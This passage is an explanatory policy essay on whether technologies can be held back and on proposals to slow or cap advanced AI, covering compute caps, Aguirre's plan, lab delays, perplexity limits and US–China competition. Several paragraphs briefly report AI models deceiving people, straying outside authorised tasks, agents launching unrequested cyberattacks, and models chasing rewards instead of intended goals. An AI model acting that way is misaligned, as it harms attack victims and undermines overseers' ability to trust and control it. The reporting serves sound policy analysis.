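That is about 690 years for an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth, 69 years for 1 point and 7 years for 10 points. A society can therefore refuse many useful technologies for a long time before competition harms it. Isolation also helps. Maas's list includes Japan's Tokugawa rulers, who restricted firearms for about 250 years but never eliminated them. The country was mostly at peace and had little to fear from foreign armies until American warships arrived in 1853.

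Danger can also weaken the pressure to compete. Grace imagines two players who each have 10 units of wealth and can spend 1 unit to build a powerful technology. If either builds it, there is a chance p of a disaster that destroys everything both own. If they avoid disaster and only one has built it, the builder takes everything the other has. The expected gains for one player are:

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
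|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If the risk, p, is below 45 per cent, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Between 45 and 90 per cent, each does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other will both hold back. Above 90 per cent, neither should build even if the other does. The thresholds depend on invented numbers, but the pattern explains why countries in a race might stop without anyone forcing them to. They would first have to agree that the risk was high, because a player who puts it at 5 per cent will keep building.

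### Do bans only delay technologies?

A defender of inevitability can reply that every ban that has held so far will eventually fail. As Drago objected to the Mechanize essay, no evidence could refute this unless the defender names a deadline. A testable version would be that bans on technologies with large, fast advantages and no good substitutes fail within, say, 30 years. A single clear exception would refute this version, but there is none among the seven cases.

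The claim could also be about how likely a ban is to fail each year. Dolly became public knowledge 29 years ago. If bans on human cloning had a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, they would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long. If the yearly chance of failure were 2 per cent, they would have had a 56 per cent chance of lasting. Their survival is therefore good evidence against rapid failure but little evidence about whether they will last for centuries. The evidence is weaker still if cloning a person only became practical later, because scientists might not have succeeded in the early years even without a ban.

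Some delays become permanent because they change the incentives. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls to 51 per cent of the original after three doublings and 11 per cent after ten. AI Impacts argues that limits on building nuclear plants kept them expensive by limiting this kind of learning. Meanwhile, wind and solar power became much cheaper, so even if regulators relaxed the rules now, there would be less reason to build the reactors that officials planned in the 1970s.

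Even a temporary delay can have very large effects. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. If a vaccine would have prevented one in ten of these deaths and the ban delayed it by 25 years, the ban led to 1.25 million deaths. The true effect is very uncertain, since no such vaccine is in general use yet.

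Grace argues that even a one-year delay is useful because it gives the world eight billion person-years to study a danger, and because alliances and public opinion can change a great deal in that time. She thinks many people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

### How AI compares

AI looks more like the technologies that governments failed to control, in both its substitutes and its payoffs. Maas observes that restraint was easier when a project would take many years, might not work and offered nothing to sell along the way. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from each new model. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) compares AI to electricity and the steam engine, which changed whole economies and armies, rather than to a single weapon. A country that gave up all AI would therefore lose far more than one that gave up biological weapons.

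Narrower AI might be a partial substitute for AGI. Grace suggests that specialised systems could bring many of the medical advances people hope for. But narrower AI will become a worse substitute if general systems become much cheaper or more capable.

AI is easier to control than encryption was because it is easier to detect and needs scarce inputs. The largest data centres use about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, so they are hard to hide. But outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are doing. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. They deal with it by going inside and taking measurements, and data centre inspectors would need similar access.

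The supply of advanced chips is also more concentrated than the supply of uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few governments could therefore restrict most of the world's supply, though China is trying to build a chip industry that needs neither company. Better algorithms would also gradually reduce the number of chips a secret project needed.

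A finished model would be much harder to control than the process of training it. Training at the largest scale needs a huge site, as enriching uranium does, but the result is a file that people can copy, as they copied PGP. Anyone who stole the model would still need chips to run it, but far fewer than it took to train it.

Preventing AGI would also require more complete success than limiting nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons controls look fairly successful because only nine countries have the weapons, but preventing AGI would mean stopping every project. AI Impacts warns that if a single system could endanger the whole world, controls as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

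## Attempts to pause or limit advanced AI

Campaigners have been asking for limits on AI since at least 2023, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic began asking for them in the autumn of 2026. A limit could delay AGI by slowing AI development, lead companies to build specialised tools instead of AGI, or prevent AGI altogether. The limits companies have accepted so far have caused delays of weeks or months.

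### Two public appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,100 people soon signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They wanted a "verifiable" pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it, Fortune (2023) reported. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

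The companies refused to pause, and no government stepped in. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. In July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. A company that paused alone would have lost ground to its rivals, and the letter carried no penalty for those that continued.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. He says the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers by studying them. This is a reasonable point about technical research, but governments could have used the time to work out how to count chips and inspect data centres, which does not require advanced models.

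The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with a much shorter statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that day that more than 700 prominent people had signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Branson. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) also lists Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. The total number of signatories later passed 50,000, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

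The 2025 statement goes much further than the 2023 letter because its prohibition has no end date. It is also more open to dispute, since it does not define a broad consensus or specify who decides when one exists. More than a year later, the United States has no such prohibition. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

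### Aguirre's plan for closing the gates

Neither appeal explained how a ban would work. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, offers a more detailed plan in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants governments to stop companies from combining all three but let them build what he calls Tool AI. For example, companies could build a drug-design program far better than any chemist if it could do nothing else and acted only on instructions.

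Aguirre proposes four measures:

- **Accounting.** Developers would measure and report all the compute they use to train and run their models, by a standard method that others could verify.
- **Hard caps.** Governments would limit the compute used to train a model, which restricts how capable it can become, and the compute used to run it, which restricts how fast it can work.
- **Liability.** Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if nobody proves negligence. Developers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour, or legal protection from this rule.
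- **Tiered regulation.** The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone developed or used them.

Governments would check compliance mainly through the chips. Only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware, so regulators could require them to build limits into it, much as phone makers build in security features. A chip might refuse to work as part of a very large cluster without a valid licence. Regulators would then need the cooperation of a few manufacturers instead of searching every building that might contain a computer. These limits would not cover the millions of chips that companies have already installed, so inspectors would have to track those separately.

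Liability would be a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion builds a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion. Liability would work better for smaller harms. The safe harbour would also give investors a reason to prefer tools. Aguirre accepts that the main thing missing is political will.

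### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

A cap on training compute loses force as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises by a factor of r each year, a fixed cap C allows developers to achieve after t years what would take this much compute today:

C × rᵗ

If each training run is capped at 10²⁶ FLOP and training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is near the upper end of estimates, the algorithms will be 3⁵, or 243, times as efficient after five years. A developer who obeys the cap could then train a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP today.

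Regulators could prevent this by lowering the cap as fast as efficiency rises. The table shows both effects for a cap that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a fixed cap buys after five years, in today's FLOP | Where a falling cap would have to be after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10²¹ |

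A fixed cap would still slow progress greatly, much as a freeze on chips would. The exception is the case in the bottom row, where AI takes over much of the research and efficiency rises far faster than before.

A falling cap would be much harder to enforce. An H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in three months takes about 32,000 such chips, which would cost roughly $170 million at $2.50 an hour each. Training one with 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP in the same time would take about 130 chips and cost around $700,000. Inspectors could probably find a site with 32,000 chips, but they would struggle to find every group of 130, which would fit in a few server racks.

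A falling cap would also restrict more and more harmless work. By the fifth year, the cap would be only slightly above the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so universities and ordinary companies training large models for science or business would need exemptions. Someone would have to decide who deserved them, and measure algorithmic progress accurately enough to set each new cap.

New information from Anthropic suggests that a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is already too high. Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were among the most capable in the world. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports his view that a regulatory threshold at this level would miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP since June. McCandlish is discussing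 when safety rules should begin to apply, but a ban on larger training runs would have the same gap. If governments had capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP in January, Anthropic could still have released most of its 2026 models.

### Models that the labs have held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a report that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is clear evidence that a leading company can give up a release while competing with rivals. Yet OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only a little longer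 for a better model.

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, Amodei announced on 30 November. He had said in September that he was convinced to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety work and that more than 100 others will follow.

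Outsiders cannot easily tell how much difference the delay makes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when the model is ready for training. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. It also released new models in September and November, so the postponement has not yet cost it any sales. These are good reasons to doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice. But a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move the date.

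Amodei also wants a law that would apply to every leading developer. After training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. Suppose that developing a new model takes six months with the latest model's help, and that researchers are half as productive with the previous model. In a 90-day wait they would do six weeks' worth of work, leaving four and a half months' worth to do after it, so the new model would take seven and a half months instead of six. If AGI were two years away and every model on the way took 25 per cent longer, AGI would arrive six months later.

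### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Besides delaying their own models, OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits for the whole industry. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on a limit, pass it only when they had adequate safeguards, and then agree on the next one. The two founders said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They still want to build smarter AI, so their plan would control the pace of superintelligence without ruling it out.

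To enforce such limits, labs need a common measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity eight days earlier. During pretraining, the initial stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss, L, measures how badly it does over N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position i:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

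perplexity = e^L

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Unlike a cap on compute, a limit on perplexity would not get weaker as pretraining methods improved, because a developer who reached the limit with less compute would still have to stop.

According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki did not specify what safety milestone would allow labs to pass a limit, how anyone would measure it or who would check.

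Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions. This can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's index of ability:

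| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. He would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and independent auditors working in the labs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the two companies measure loss on different data and that the ability scores come from different test settings. Even so, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to dismiss.

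Labs could also cheat on a limit on pre-training perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

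Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models built on pretrained models with the same perplexity. Their ability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading labs, a limit on perplexity that labs honestly followed could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would slow progress that much, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

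A limit of this kind can also lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends, because labs would have good reason to keep looking for better algorithms in the meantime. If efficiency tripled each year and the limit lasted two years, labs could become nine times as efficient as soon as it ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that the jump would do harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighed the time gained, and that regulators could lift the limit gradually.

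### Voters and data centres

Public opinion in the United States favours slower AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll in which 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. A comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, while 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

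Voters in 10 states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes are weaker evidence of opposition to AGI than they look, because opponents of data centres mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. They might object to a steelworks for the same reasons. A company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, or abroad. But sites with enough electricity are already scarce, so many local refusals could slow the growth of computing power, even if most voters did not intend to slow AI.

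Polls also do not show how much people would give up to slow AI development. Someone may tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast and still vote on wages or healthcare. Politicians have a stronger reason to act if voters connect AI to a loss they have already felt, such as a higher electricity bill.

### Can rivals hold to a limit?

Competition between companies is the most immediate obstacle to slowing AI development. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic first offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, so a single refusal would have freed it from having to act. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, which leads others to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He now wants binding rules, because one company that refused to comply could endanger everyone.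 He also notes that some forms of coordination between rivals would be legally difficult without government support.

Competition between countries is harder to deal with, because no government can make laws for other countries. Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months. If American labs halved their pace and Chinese labs kept theirs, a lead of six and a half months would last 13 months.

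ChinaTalk expects the lead to last longer than this, because Chinese labs rely on American progress. They train their models on the output of American models (distillation) and copy techniques that American labs have shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to copy. If the Chinese pace fell by a quarter while the American pace halved, the same lead would last 26 months. The United States could therefore slow down for a year or two without an agreement, but probably not for ten years.

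US officials may never feel that their country's lead in AI is large enough to slow down, even if it is in theory, so a wider lead may not persuade them to accept limits. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

Open-weight models make limits on advanced AI harder to maintain. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies, and other groups can train the model further for a small fraction of what the original training cost. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If these models stay about seven months behind the best American ones, an ability that American labs withhold could be free to download within a year. A lasting limit would have to cover the publication of models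 as well as their training.

Those who think limits are feasible can point to the small number of companies involved. Five developers make most of the leading models, and all of them depend on a chip supply that a few governments could restrict. An agreement among five companies is far easier to negotiate and verify than one among 500. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Amodei reports that the White House has urged similar steps across the industry. The United States and China have also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

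The leading labs have also started to exchange previously secret information. OpenAI published years of data on its pretraining loss, which *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a real sacrifice by the company. Anthropic responded within two weeks. Companies that intended only to race would have little reason to share such information. Still, this exchange is far from an enforceable agreement, since neither company has promised to stop at any particular level.

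### Slowing, redirecting and preventing

Slowing is the most achievable of the three aims because it can succeed even if some groups refuse to take part. If the five leading developers slowed down while a sixth, seven months behind, kept going, the slowdown would still delay the most advanced AI by up to seven months. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies will accept small setbacks of this kind, though they have not yet accepted a large one.

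Redirecting AI would be harder, because companies would have to give up their most profitable plans for as long as the policy lasted. Aguirre's safe harbour would reward them for building tools, but their main products are already general systems that are increasingly autonomous. Anthropic has transferred staff to safety work but is still trying to build the same kind of AI. Governments would also have to define the forbidden combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence precisely enough for a court to apply, and companies would have strong reasons to build systems that fell just short of it.

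None of the labs is proposing to prevent AGI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and labs could pass OpenAI's limits when they were ready. Casar and Sanders want a permanent ban, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers. To prevent AGI, governments would need an international agreement that covered every capable group, controlled the publication of models and tightened its limits as algorithms improved. Such an agreement would be easiest to enforce now, while the most capable systems still come from a few companies with large data centres.
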